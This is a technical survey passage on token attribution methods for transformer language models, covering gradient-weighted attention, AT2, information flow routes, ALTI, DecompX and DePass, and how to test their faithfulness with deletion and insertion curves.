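In the verb experiment, the final layer's raw weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with occlusion scores, against 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Rollout and flow use only attention weights, so they ignore value vectors and feed-forward blocks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the internal vectors change. Some later methods still multiply across layers but replace the attention weights with better scores for each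 layer, such as Kobayashi and colleagues' vector lengths.

### Gradient-weighted attention

Another fix is to multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the target score with respect to that weight. The product takes into account the target, the value vector and the sign. In the three-token example without the cap, the gradients equal the values 0, 2 and 2, so the products are 0, 0.6 and 0.2. With the cap, the gradients are all zero, so this method has the same saturation problem described in the previous section.

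Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM is a recent variant for language models. To explain the next token's logit, it works through these steps:

1. Run the model and save the queries, keys and values in the chosen layers.
2. Run a backward pass to get w, the gradient of the logit with respect to the attention block's output at the last position.
3. Compare the last position's query with each token's key, and rescale the results so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the result for token i λᵢ.
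4. Compute Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ w · vᵢ), where vᵢ is the token's value vector.
5. Combine the scores across layers and normalise them.

The third step replaces the softmax, which Huang and Chan consider too concentrated on a few tokens, with a rescaling. Suppose a sink and two content tokens have query–key results of 10, 2 and 0. Softmax gives the first content token a weight of about 0.0003, while the rescaling gives it 0.2. An idle head can therefore appear to attend to the content tokens. The token with the lowest result always scores zero, however large its value vector. In tests that removed or restored tokens in order of their scores, Grad-ELLM did better with softmax weights than with rescaled ones on Llama 3.1 8B, and the two versions were about equal on Mistral 7B.

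The fourth step discards negative evidence separately in each layer. If a token contributes +2 in one layer and −2 in another, adding up the layers gives 2 instead of 0. A researcher who wants signed scores can leave out the maximum.

The number of layers is another setting to report. Huang and Chan tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers, and chose the best for each dataset and model using the same kind of test as in their main results. A new project would need to make this choice on separate examples. Grad-ELLM attributes the output to value vectors inside the network, so it doesn't undo the mixing of tokens in upper layers.

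### Learning which heads to use

AT2, the method introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, uses experiments to decide how much each head should count. It gives a passage s the score

score(s) = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ Attnₗₕ(s)

where Attnₗₕ(s) is the attention from the answer to the passage in head h of layer l, and θₗₕ is that head's coefficient. Averaging over heads is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal.

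To learn the coefficients, AT2 blocks attention to a random half of the context tokens and measures the probability of the original answer. It repeats this 32 times for each of 2,000 training examples. It then adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the log-odds of the answer. Because correlation ignores scale, AT2 scores can be used to rank passages but don't estimate how far the log-probability would fall if a passage were blocked.

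Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes for each model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less time than one forward pass, even if the attention weights have to be recomputed. A regression that needs 32 forward passes per answer reaches the same total after about 2,000 answers. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, so one training run can serve several projects.

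The strongest evidence for learning the coefficients comes from Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging all heads worked poorly but AT2 performed about as well as regression on many removals. AT2 doesn't always do better than averaging, though. Tang and colleagues used both methods to trace statements back through conversations and scored how well each recovered the links between turns. With Llama 3.1 8B, plain averaging did about as well as AT2 on the smaller of two datasets and clearly better on the larger one, scoring 52.5 out of 100 against 40.3. With Qwen2.5 7B, AT2 scored higher on the larger dataset, 62.8 against 55.0.

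Another limit of AT2 is that it uses the same coefficients for every prompt, so it can't represent a head that supports the answer in one prompt and opposes it in another. It also learns from the effects of blocking attention, so in its scores, removing an input means blocking attention to it.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Much of the criticism of attention as attribution dates from 2019 and concerns an older kind of model. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which carry information from word to word in a running state. A single attention layer then combined these states into one vector for the classifier.

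In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace proposed that attention weights should agree with other measures of importance and that different weights should lead to different predictions. The recurrent models they tested generally failed both requirements. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, compared with 0.65 for a simpler model that processed each word separately. For one negative review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and got practically the same prediction. They concluded that highlighting "waste" as the reason would be misleading.

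Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a more lenient test of whether the weights identified the important inputs to the attention layer, ignoring any mixing before it. They set weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. Removing the item with the highest weight left the decision unchanged in at least 84% of documents on all four datasets, probably in part because documents repeat their evidence. They then removed several items in order of either attention weight or gradient. For 10 of 16 models that mixed words before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals in more than half of the documents. They described attention as a noisy predictor of importance.

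Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but disputed their test with altered weights, because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation without being the only possible one.

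The four checks proposed in "Attention is not not Explanation" include fixing the attention weights to be uniform. Some tasks barely needed learned weights, and on news topics the F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Another check retrained the model with different random seeds to measure how much the weights vary between ordinary training runs. A third trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention. This worked, but the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

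Finally, they used the weights to guide a simple classifier that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The original weights therefore contained useful information about the words. But on one medical dataset, the adversarial weights worked just as well. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend the adversarial training to question answering and inference, but could not produce different attention patterns on those tasks.

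In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) shifted the debate to what the explanation is for. They observed that researchers often use attention to show a model developer which input tokens mattered most. For that purpose, they saw no compelling reason to use attention and recommended methods designed to score inputs.

The specific numbers from 2019 don't transfer to transformers, because changing the weights in one final attention layer is quite different from changing them in a network where every layer depends on the attention below it. But the concern about mixing applies even more strongly to transformers, which mix tokens in every layer. Redundant evidence causes the same difficulty in transformers as in the earlier models. Bastings and Filippova's argument also applies, because it depends on the question and not on the architecture. AT2's results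 support part of the defence by showing that a suitable combination of heads can predict the effects of removal even where the plain average fails.

### When attention is a reasonable first look

Attention works best for finding the passage from which a model copied a name, number or phrase. The head that copies the text has to attend to it, and the researcher can check whether the passage matches the answer. Researchers can average the attention weights across heads, or use AT2 if trained coefficients exist for the model, and then delete the top few passages to confirm the result. This takes far fewer model runs than removing every passage in turn.

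Single-step attribution works less well when information has passed through intermediate text. In an airline conversation that Tang and colleagues studied, the assistant promised a refund because of the customer's health and insurance. Single-step attribution gave its highest score to a recent message confirming the cancellation, which contained nothing about refund eligibility, and missed the customer's original statement.

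Raw attention weights are unsuitable for finding evidence against an answer or explaining why the model preferred one word to another. Gradients or signed contributions are a better starting point for those questions.

Linear attention layers compress earlier tokens into a running summary of fixed size and compute no softmax weights. In the simplest form, the output at position i is Σⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ, where q, k and v are the query, key and value vectors. The products qᵢ · kⱼ resemble weights, but they can be negative and don't have to sum to 1, so a researcher can't simply average them with softmax weights. Some versions also fade or overwrite parts of the summary as new tokens arrive. If a model combines linear and softmax attention, a heat map from the softmax layers omits the information that passed through the linear layers. Occlusion works on such a model without modification.

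## Forward-only decomposition and information flow routes

Forward-only decomposition follows the vectors that attention heads copy between positions, not just the attention weights. It uses values saved from a single forward pass to split each internal vector into parts that came from different tokens.

### Turning a layer into a sum

After a forward pass, the attention weights and the normalisation divisors are known numbers, and forward-only methods treat them as constants. The output of the attention block at position i is then

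Σₕ Σⱼ aʰᵢⱼ xⱼ L Wʰ

plus any biases. Here h runs over the heads and j over the positions that i can read. The matrix L carries out the frozen normalisation, and Wʰ combines the head's value and output matrices. Each term comes from a single position, and the residual stream adds one more, the vector xᵢ itself.

Freezing normalisation leaves out how one token's contribution rescales another's. Suppose a vector (6, 8) is the sum of (6, 0) from token A and (0, 8) from token B, and normalisation divides it by its length, 10. The parts become (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8). Without B, A's part would have become (1, 0), so B also shrank A's part, but the decomposition attributes only (0, 0.8) to B.

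The sum also covers only one layer. The methods below differ mainly in how they trace the way tokens mix across layers and how they handle the feed-forward blocks.

### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita represent a forward pass as a graph. Each node is the vector at one position after one attention or feed-forward block, and its incoming edges come from the block's input vectors. A node after an attention block has one incoming edge for each head and source position, plus one for the residual stream. A node after a feed-forward block has two incoming edges from the same position, one through the block and one for the residual stream.

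Every node is the sum of its incoming vectors, y = z₁ + … + zₘ. The importance of an edge depends on how close its vector is to this sum:

proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁)

importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ, y)

For example, suppose three vectors sum to (4, 2), which has an L1 norm (‖·‖₁) of 4 + 2 = 6. The last column below shows how much each vector adds to the logit of a token whose output vector is (−0.5, 2).

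| Vector | Distance to the sum | Proximity | Importance | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | −1.5 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| (0, −1) | 7 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |

The method extracts the important part of the graph from the top down:

1. Start from the last-layer vector at the position that predicts the token.
2. Compute the importance of every edge into that node.
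3. Keep the edges above a threshold τ, and add the nodes they come from.
4. Repeat for each new node until the search reaches the embeddings.

Ferrando and Voita use thresholds (τ) from 0.01 to 0.04. In a model with 32 heads, a position that can attend to 100 tokens has 3,200 attention edges, so their average importance is at most about 0.0003. A passage could therefore matter through hundreds of small edges and still be missing from the graph. An easy test for this is to halve τ and check whether new passages appear.

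The first experiments compared the routes with circuits, the sets of components that earlier researchers had found by activation patching. One task used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". In GPT-2 small, the routes included most of the attention heads in the known circuit and several that patching had not identified. Those extra heads were equally active in prompts with three different names, so they seem to perform general functions that the model also uses on other text. Comparing routes between two prompts therefore helps isolate what is specific to one of them.

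Unexpectedly, the routes in Llama 2 7B also showed that the first period in a text often passed through most layers almost unchanged and functioned like the start token for later tokens. This happened even with the period in "St. Thomas". A researcher who excludes the start token as an attention sink should check the first period too.

These experiments concern heads, layers and kinds of text. They don't test whether deleting the tokens at the ends of the routes changes the model's answer.

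### From routes to token scores

An edge's importance measures closeness to a representation, not support for an output token. In the table above, the edge with the highest importance lowers the token's logit by 1.5, while the edge with zero importance lowers it by 2. Like attention weights, the importances don't depend on which next token the researcher wants to explain.

The result is a graph, so getting token scores takes another step, usually the path sum from attention rollout with edge importances in place of attention weights. If the search has removed edges, the remaining importances at each node need rescaling to sum to 1.

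Feed-forward blocks don't affect this calculation. Both edges into a feed-forward node come from the same position, so together they carry all of the node's importance, however it is divided between them. The token scores therefore don't reflect how the block changes the content of the vector. In a language model, the path sum is also biased toward early tokens, as rollout is.

### ALTI and ALTI-Logit

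The proximity formula comes from ALTI, which *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* introduced in 2022. ALTI keeps every edge, computes one table of contributions per layer and multiplies the tables to get token scores. It uses proximity instead of Kobayashi and colleagues' vector lengths, which would rank (1, 3) ahead of (3, 0) in the table above. ALTI measures proximity with L1 distance because a few entries in a model's vectors can be very large, and squaring them would make them dominate the distance.

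In tests on BERT with short film reviews, deleting ALTI's top tokens lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.317 on average, compared with 0.223 for integrated gradients and 0.074 for attention rollout. Most of ALTI's advantage over vector lengths came from using a distance, since replacing lengths with ordinary (L2) distance increased the drop from 0.134 to 0.300, and using L1 distance instead increased it only to 0.317. ALTI's scores also varied less than gradient scores across ten copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. However, ALTI stops at the final vector, so it gives the same scores for "positive" and "negative".

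ALTI-Logit extends ALTI to the model's output. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) first measure how much each position's vector adds to the target's logit through attention in each layer, then use ALTI's tables to trace those amounts back to the input tokens. In their example, the vector at position 2 adds 10 to the logit of "time" and the vector at position 3 adds 4. "Upon" accounts for half of the vector at position 2 and a quarter of the one at position 3, so its attribution is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

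ALTI-Logit's token scores are signed, and subtracting the foil's scores from the target's explains a logit difference. But the method does not divide the feed-forward blocks' direct contributions among the tokens. If the logit is 14 and the feed-forward blocks contributed 8 directly, the token scores account for only 6. Researchers should report this unassigned amount, especially for factual questions, where it may be large.

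The 2023 tests checked whether the scores picked out the word that determines a grammatical form. ALTI-Logit did better than gradients and erasure, particularly when that word was far from the prediction. Arras and colleagues later found that the test set often had the wrong subject labelled, because it used the first one in the sentence. With correct labels, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 means the subject always ranks first. ALTI-Logit does not do best on every newer model, as a later section describes.

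### DecompX

Multiplying tables of shares loses information about what each token contributed. Suppose a position's vector is (1, 1), with (1, 0) from token A and (0, 1) from token B. Each token has a share of one half. If a head in the next layer copies only the first entry, everything it copies comes from A, but the path sum still assigns half the credit to B.

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by carrying the separate vectors through the whole network. Each position holds one vector per input token, and these always add up to the position's actual vector. In the example, the next layer would receive (1, 0) from A and nothing from B.

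A feed-forward neuron needs an extra rule because its nonlinear function g acts on z, the sum of the tokens' parts. DecompX replaces g with a straight line through the origin and the point (z, g(z)). It multiplies each token's part by the line's slope, g(z)/z, so the parts still sum to g(z). DecompX also divides each bias among the tokens, giving more to those whose vectors have a larger absolute dot product with it. It then carries each token's vector through the classifier's output layers, which gives the token a signed score for each class.

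DecompX freezes the same quantities as CP-LRP, the version of relevance propagation that holds attention weights constant. With those quantities frozen, the network is linear apart from biases, so computing contributions forward or backward gives the same result. If both methods leave out biases, their scores for a given output are therefore identical. CP-LRP works backward and explains one output per pass, while DecompX works forward and carries many more vectors, but scores every output and every internal vector at once.

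In tests on BERT with short film reviews, masking DecompX's top tokens lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.627 on average, compared with 0.416 for ALTI and 0.340 for integrated gradients. Leaving out the output layers worsened DecompX's results more than leaving out the feed-forward blocks or the biases. Modarressi and colleagues tested only BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, so these results don't show how well the method works on models that generate text.

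In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained sentiment classifiers so that attention in the top layer matched the words people had marked as important, then checked the result with ALTI and DecompX. The attention weights' agreement with the marked words rose from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100, but ALTI's rose only from 59.0 to 64.5, and DecompX's stayed at about 58. The training had changed the attention map, but there was little sign that the classifiers relied more on the marked words. A method that covers every layer can expose this kind of mismatch.

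### DePass

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, apply the same idea to generative models such as Llama and Qwen. Let xᵢ←ₘ be the part of position i's vector that comes from token m. DePass computes these parts as follows:

1. At the embeddings, position i's whole vector belongs to token i, and all its other parts are zero.
2. At each normalisation step, scale every part by the factor that the original run applied to the whole vector.
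3. In each attention head, move the parts between positions with the original attention weights, and add them to the parts for the same token.
4. In each feed-forward block, divide every neuron's output among the tokens.
5. At the last position, take the dot product of each part with the target token's output vector.

For step 4, DePass uses a softmax. If fₖ is the vector that neuron k compares with its input, token m's share of the neuron's output is

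αₘₖ = exp(fₖ · xᵢ←ₘ) / Σₙ exp(fₖ · xᵢ←ₙ)

where n runs over all the tokens. The shares sum to 1, so the parts add up exactly to the original vector in every layer, and the token scores add up to the logit.

The DePass scores for "The capital of France is" show how much the scores depend on the target. The second column has the scores for "Paris", and the third has those for "known", another possible continuation. The last column is the difference between the two.

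| Token | "Paris" | "known" | "Paris" minus "known" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.39 |
| The | 1.20 | 1.91 | −0.71 |
| capital | **8.94** | **6.00** | 2.94 |
| of | 1.02 | 1.41 | −0.39 |
| France | 5.06 | 1.80 | **3.26** |
| is | 1.20 | 1.41 | −0.21 |
| Sum | 17.12 | 12.62 | 4.50 |

"Capital" has the highest score for "Paris", but it also strongly supports "known". "France" contributes most to the model's preference for "Paris" over "known".

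Hong and colleagues tested the scores on Llama 2 13B with short factual prompts and with the task about Mary and John. Deleting the tokens DePass ranked highest reduced the probability of the correct answer much more than deleting those chosen by gradient or attention methods. When they kept only the top tokens, the methods performed about equally, with attention slightly ahead. The comparison did not include occlusion or relevance propagation.

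DePass also scored poorly in absolute terms on the second kind of test. On Llama 2 7B, keeping only the half of the tokens that DePass ranked highest in the factual prompts changed the answer's probability by 82% on average. Half of a very short prompt is often not a sentence, so this result may partly reflect how the model handles fragments.

Because DePass splits every internal vector, it can also explain values other than logits, such as a classifier's output. Hong and colleagues trained a classifier to detect false statements from internal vectors, then used DePass to find the input tokens responsible for its output. Llama 2 7B answered 57.5% of one set of factual questions correctly, but only 10.2% when the prompt included a false statement. Deleting the tokens that DePass identified raised accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for deleting the same number of tokens whose own vectors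 the classifier labeled false. On another dataset, however, the simpler method did better with both Qwen2 models.

### Why an exact sum can still mislead

It is tempting to treat exact reconstruction as proof of faithfulness, since nothing is missing from the total. But many different sets of scores have the same total. The three-token example from the first section shows the problem. The head's sum of 0.8 consisted of 0 from A, 0.6 from B and 0.2 from C, and a cap reduced the output to 0.5. If the cap is a feed-forward neuron, the two splitting rules give:

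| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, as in DecompX | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Softmax, as in DePass | 0.124 | 0.225 | 0.151 | 0.5 |

Both rows reconstruct the output exactly, but the softmax gives a quarter of the credit to A, which added nothing, because exp(0) is 1. Taken literally, the formula also gives credit to tokens that come later in the prompt, whose parts at this position are zero, so an implementation needs to exclude them. The softmax also depends on scale. If all three inputs were ten times larger, B's share would rise from 45% to 98%, while the proportional shares would not change.

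Hong and colleagues compared the softmax with two other rules on Llama 2 7B. Deleting the top 10% of tokens lowered the answer's probability by 81% with the softmax, 65% with shares rescaled from the lowest value, and 59% with a proportional split. All three preserve the total, so the differences come only from how they divide it. The softmax did best in this test, but Hong and colleagues describe its origin as heuristic. The official code, TsinghuaC3I's *DePass Attribution Toolkit*, lets users choose the rule, so a write-up should state which one it used.

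The softmax also makes scores depend on how the researcher groups tokens. In one prompt, the three tokens of the surname "Darrieux" have scores that sum to 6.05 when scored separately. When DePass treats the surname as one unit from the start, the surname's score is 4.12, although the total for the prompt barely changes. A proportional rule would give the same score either way. A researcher who wants word scores should choose the units before running DePass.

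### What frozen attention leaves out

Like CP-LRP, forward-only methods with frozen attention give a token no credit for changing the heads' attention weights. In the prompt about Mary and John, the model has to use the fact that John's name appears twice. Suppose a head at the last position puts 0.9 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.1 on the first "John". Attending fully to "Mary" would add 2 to the logit difference between the two names, and attending fully to the first "John" would subtract 2, so the head contributes 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6.

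If replacing the second "John" with "Susan" changes both weights to 0.5, the head's contribution falls to zero, so all 1.6 depended on the second "John". Frozen attention would assign 1.8 to "Mary", −0.2 to the first "John" and 0 to the second. These scores add up to exactly 1.6, but they omit the second "John"'s effect on the attention weights.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They explain that each attention score depends on pairs of vectors, so dividing it among tokens would require a score for every pair, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of parts. AttnLRP passes some credit to the queries and keys, but it estimates their effect from gradients. Fun-Cry's *UNPACK*, the code for a 2026 method by Chen, van Stein and Plaat, traces queries, keys and values after a single forward pass, without gradients. It supports only the GPT-2 and Pythia model families,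 and the researcher still has to choose among six settings for dividing the credit.

With attention weights frozen, decomposition describes what happened in the original run. Occlusion can push a model into unfamiliar states, and later layers sometimes compensate for a missing component, which hides its normal role. Decomposition avoids both problems because it doesn't change the run, but for the same reason it can't determine what the model would have done without a token. If a token has a low decomposition score but replacing it changes the answer, the researcher should compare the attention weights in the two runs. A large shift suggests that the token affected the answer by changing where the model attended.

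### The claim of being 100 times faster

Ferrando and Voita report that information flow routes are about 100 times faster than patching. On a batch of 50 prompts from the Mary and John task, their method took 5 seconds, while ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits automatically, took 8 minutes. ACDC is slow because it patches one edge of the model's graph at a time, running a forward pass for each one.

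The 8-minute figure comes from the published ACDC results, so hardware differences could account for part of the gap. The outputs also differ, since ACDC searches for one circuit that explains the difference between two sets of prompts, while information flow routes give a separate graph for each prediction. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason to try information flow routes first to find which heads matter.

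The figure doesn't apply to scoring input tokens, because input×gradient is already fast. Information flow routes avoid input×gradient's backward pass but require computing a vector and a distance for every edge. Arras and colleagues group ALTI-Logit, which takes two forward passes, with relevance propagation and simple gradient methods by the amount of computation required. DePass's largest reported speed-up is also over ablating neurons one at a time, not over gradients.

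## How to test whether an attribution is faithful

Scores can credit the wrong tokens even when they add up exactly to the logit, and a convincing heat map shows only that the attribution is plausible. The usual test of faithfulness is to remove tokens in order of their scores and check whether removing high-scoring tokens changes the output more than removing low-scoring ones.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

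DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, introduced the two most common measures. Let s(x) be the target score on the full input and T the k highest-scored tokens or sentences. Then

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without T)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(T alone)

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because removing its top tokens makes the answer less likely, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those tokens leaves the answer nearly as likely. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. Both scores depend on k, so a project should report them at several values of k, such as 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens.

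The two measures can disagree when a document repeats evidence. If it states a fact twice and T contains only one of the statements, T alone may fully support the answer, but removing T changes nothing because the other statement remains.

### A worked deletion curve

A deletion curve repeats the removal for every k. In this invented example, a document has five sentences, A to E. The answer's log-probability is −1 with the whole document and −11 with none of it. An attribution method scores the sentences 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the researcher removes them in alphabetical order. For comparison, the researcher also removes them in a random order: D, C, A, E, B.

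| Sentences removed | Log-probability, method's order | Response left | Log-probability, random order | Response left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.00 | −1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −6 | 0.50 | −1.5 | 0.95 |
| 2 | −9 | 0.20 | −2.5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | −10 | 0.10 | −7.5 | 0.35 |
| 4 | −10.5 | 0.05 | −8 | 0.30 |
| 5 | −11 | 0 | −11 | 0 |

The "response left" columns rescale the log-probability so that every curve runs from 1 to 0:

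rₖ = (sₖ − s_empty) / (s_full − s_empty)

The area under the curve, with N steps, is

(1/N) × [(r₀ + r_N)/2 + r₁ + … + r_N₋₁]

This gives 0.27 for the method and 0.59 for the random ranking. Lower is better, because a good ranking makes the response fall early. This random order scored slightly worse than the average of 0.50 over all 120 possible orders, so a project should average many random rankings instead of using one.

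At k = 2, comprehensiveness is 8 for the method and 1.5 for the random ranking. The sentences' effects are additive in this example, so keeping only A and B gives a log-probability of −3 and a sufficiency of 2. Keeping only D and C gives a log-probability of −9.5 and a sufficiency of 8.5.

An insertion curve starts with the empty document and restores the highest-scored sentences first. Here the response rises through 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 to 1. The area under the curve is 0.73, and a larger area is better. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that inserting the top k parts is the same as removing all the others. An insertion curve therefore uses the same inputs as a deletion curve that removes the lowest-scored parts first. The insertion curve can detect an important sentence that the method ranked last, which the early part of an ordinary deletion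 curve would miss.

### RISE and MAS

Recent papers often call these areas RISE, after an image attribution method from 2018 that came with the deletion and insertion tests. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, use the deletion version for long answers from language models. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, give the steps in detail:

1. Save the model's full response and compute its log-probability on the original prompt.
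2. Replace the highest-scored tokens with the end-of-sequence token, in 20 steps, and recompute the log-probability of the same response after each step.
3. Rescale the results as above, and clip them to between 0 and 1.
4. Replace each value with the lowest value so far, so that the curve never rises.
5. Compute the area.

Step 4 can hide evidence against the answer. If the response falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.6 when a sentence that opposes the answer is removed, the recorded curve stays at 0.2.

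RISE values from different papers may not be comparable. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of the total log-probability. Suppose a 100-token answer has a log-probability of −20 on the full prompt, −120 on the empty one and −70 at an intermediate step. After rescaling, the response at that step is 0.50 with log-probabilities but 0.38 with the geometric mean.

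RISE also uses only the order of the scores. Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, introduced MAS to take their sizes into account. Let aₖ be the share of the total positive attribution that remains in the input after step k. MAS adds a penalty for the gap between this share and the response:

zₖ = rₖ + |aₖ − rₖ|

In Liang and colleagues' version, the researcher clips z to between 0 and 1, stretches the curve to fill that range and computes the area. For the method in the table, the remaining shares are 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, and MAS is 0.32. If the scores had been 90, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the order and the RISE value of 0.27 would be the same, but MAS would rise to 0.40, because A would have 90% of the total score while removing it only halves the response. Negative scores count as zero, so finding evidence against an answer does not improve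 a method's MAS.

Both measures divide by the difference between the full and empty scores, so they become unstable when the input barely affects the answer. In its MAS tests, *FRInGe* (2026) includes an image only if the classifier is more confident on it than on the blurred reference, by more than a tiny threshold. The same images therefore qualify for every attribution method. A text project can use a similar rule, as long as it reports how many prompts it excluded.

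### How removal tests mislead

A removal test favours methods that resemble the removal it uses. Liang and colleagues' method, DeltaTrace, divides up the change in log-probability caused by replacing all the source tokens with the end-of-sequence token. Their deletion test uses the same replacement and ends on the same input, so DeltaTrace's low RISE values partly reflect this match. Huang and Chan make a similar point about value zeroing. They expect it, in theory, to do best on deletion tests that measure changes in probability, because it measures the effect of zeroing directly.

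In *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, Walker et al. choose the order and size of the scores for image patches by optimising faithfulness measures directly. Their maps beat seven existing methods by an average of 12% across 12 measures. The maps may be useful for predicting the effect of removing patches, but a high score on a measure the method has optimised is not independent evidence of faithfulness.

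Another problem is that removing tokens can create unnatural inputs, as the section on occlusion discussed. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, divide faithfulness into two conditions. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of a change to within a stated tolerance. Validity means that training prepared the model for that kind of change. Their model was trained to fill in masked tokens, so masking a token meets the validity condition. Most generative models had no such training, so a method can pass a removal test on them by finding the tokens whose removal most confuses the model.

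Removal tests can also rank methods differently from tests that remove nothing. Liang and colleagues checked how often seven methods found all the supporting facts for 48 HotpotQA questions. AttnLRP did best, at 87.5%, but had the worst RISE value. A ranking scores well on a removal test if it finds any text whose loss disrupts the response, including instructions, whereas the other test counts only the supporting facts.

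### Soft-NC and Soft-NS

Zhao and Shan proposed soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that treat each token's score as a probability. The researcher first scales the scores to between 0 and 1. Soft-NS, the sufficiency version, then keeps token i's embedding with probability sᵢ, the token's scaled score, and otherwise replaces it with a zero embedding. Soft-NC, the comprehensiveness version, keeps the embedding with probability 1 − sᵢ.

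The result depends on how far the next-token probabilities move from the original p to a new distribution q, measured by the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = √[½ Σₜ (√pₜ − √qₜ)²]

With D_keep and D_remove for the distances in the two versions, and D₀ for the distance when every embedding is zero, the formulas are

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

Soft-NC = D_remove / D₀

Higher is better for both. Huang and Chan found that the comparison is unfair, because the expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores. A method with larger scores keeps more of the text, whether or not it ranks the words well. These are their results for Soft-NS on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B:

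| Scores | Average words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | **0.138** |
| Gradient norm | 21 | 0.087 |
| Input×gradient | 19 | 0.086 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own method. With Soft-NC, large scores cause more words to be removed instead of kept. Random scores gained little from that here, getting 0.005 compared with 0.005 to 0.006 for the gradient methods.

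Huang and Chan's correction, π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS, raises every score to a power α, with α set so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose one method scores three words 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, and another scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The rankings are identical, but the first method keeps 1.1 words on average and the second keeps 1.6. Squaring the second method's scores gives the first method's, so after the correction both methods get the same result. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the resulting curve.

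After the correction, random scores ranked last on average under Soft-NS on both models tested. The corrected Soft-NC separated the methods less well, and random scores still beat some established methods on average. The correction matches only the number of words, not how much information they contain. A score of zero stays zero for any positive α, so a method that gives most words zero can't reach a high π unless the researcher first adds a small constant.

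### Letting attention adjust or holding it fixed

Huang and Chan run their tests in two ways. With dynamic routing, the model recomputes its attention weights on the altered input. With fixed routing, it reuses the weights from the original run, so the altered tokens affect the output mainly through the content the heads copy.

The choice of routing can decide which method looks faithful. In the earlier prompt about Mary and John, the second "John" mattered because it changed where a head attended. Removing it has a large effect through that head under dynamic routing but none under fixed routing. Fixed routing therefore favors methods that freeze attention, such as CP-LRP and DePass, and can't reveal what they leave out. Measuring what would happen if the text changed requires dynamic routing. Fixed routing is useful as an additional test of whether a method fails because it ignores changes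 in attention.

### Planted evidence

A researcher can also write prompts for which the right answer is known in advance. Pan and colleagues insert sentences such as "The special magic number for X is Y" into unrelated essays and ask for the number. They also hide chains of variable assignments, in which the model has to follow one variable to the next. They keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, then compute

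Recovery rate = planted tokens in the top 10% of the ranking / all planted tokens

The numbers are arbitrary, so the model can't have memorised them in training. Changing the planted number and checking that the answer changes with it further confirms that the model used the sentence.

A random ranking recovers 10% of the evidence tokens on average, so a lower score is worse than chance. On the task with eight planted keys, all six methods in Pan and colleagues' comparison scored below 8%, and four scored 1.2% or less. These methods ranked other text above the evidence. The maximum possible score can also be well below 100%. If a 1,024-token prompt contains eight evidence sentences of 20 tokens each, the evidence totals 160 tokens but the top 10% includes only 102, so even a perfect ranking recovers 64%.

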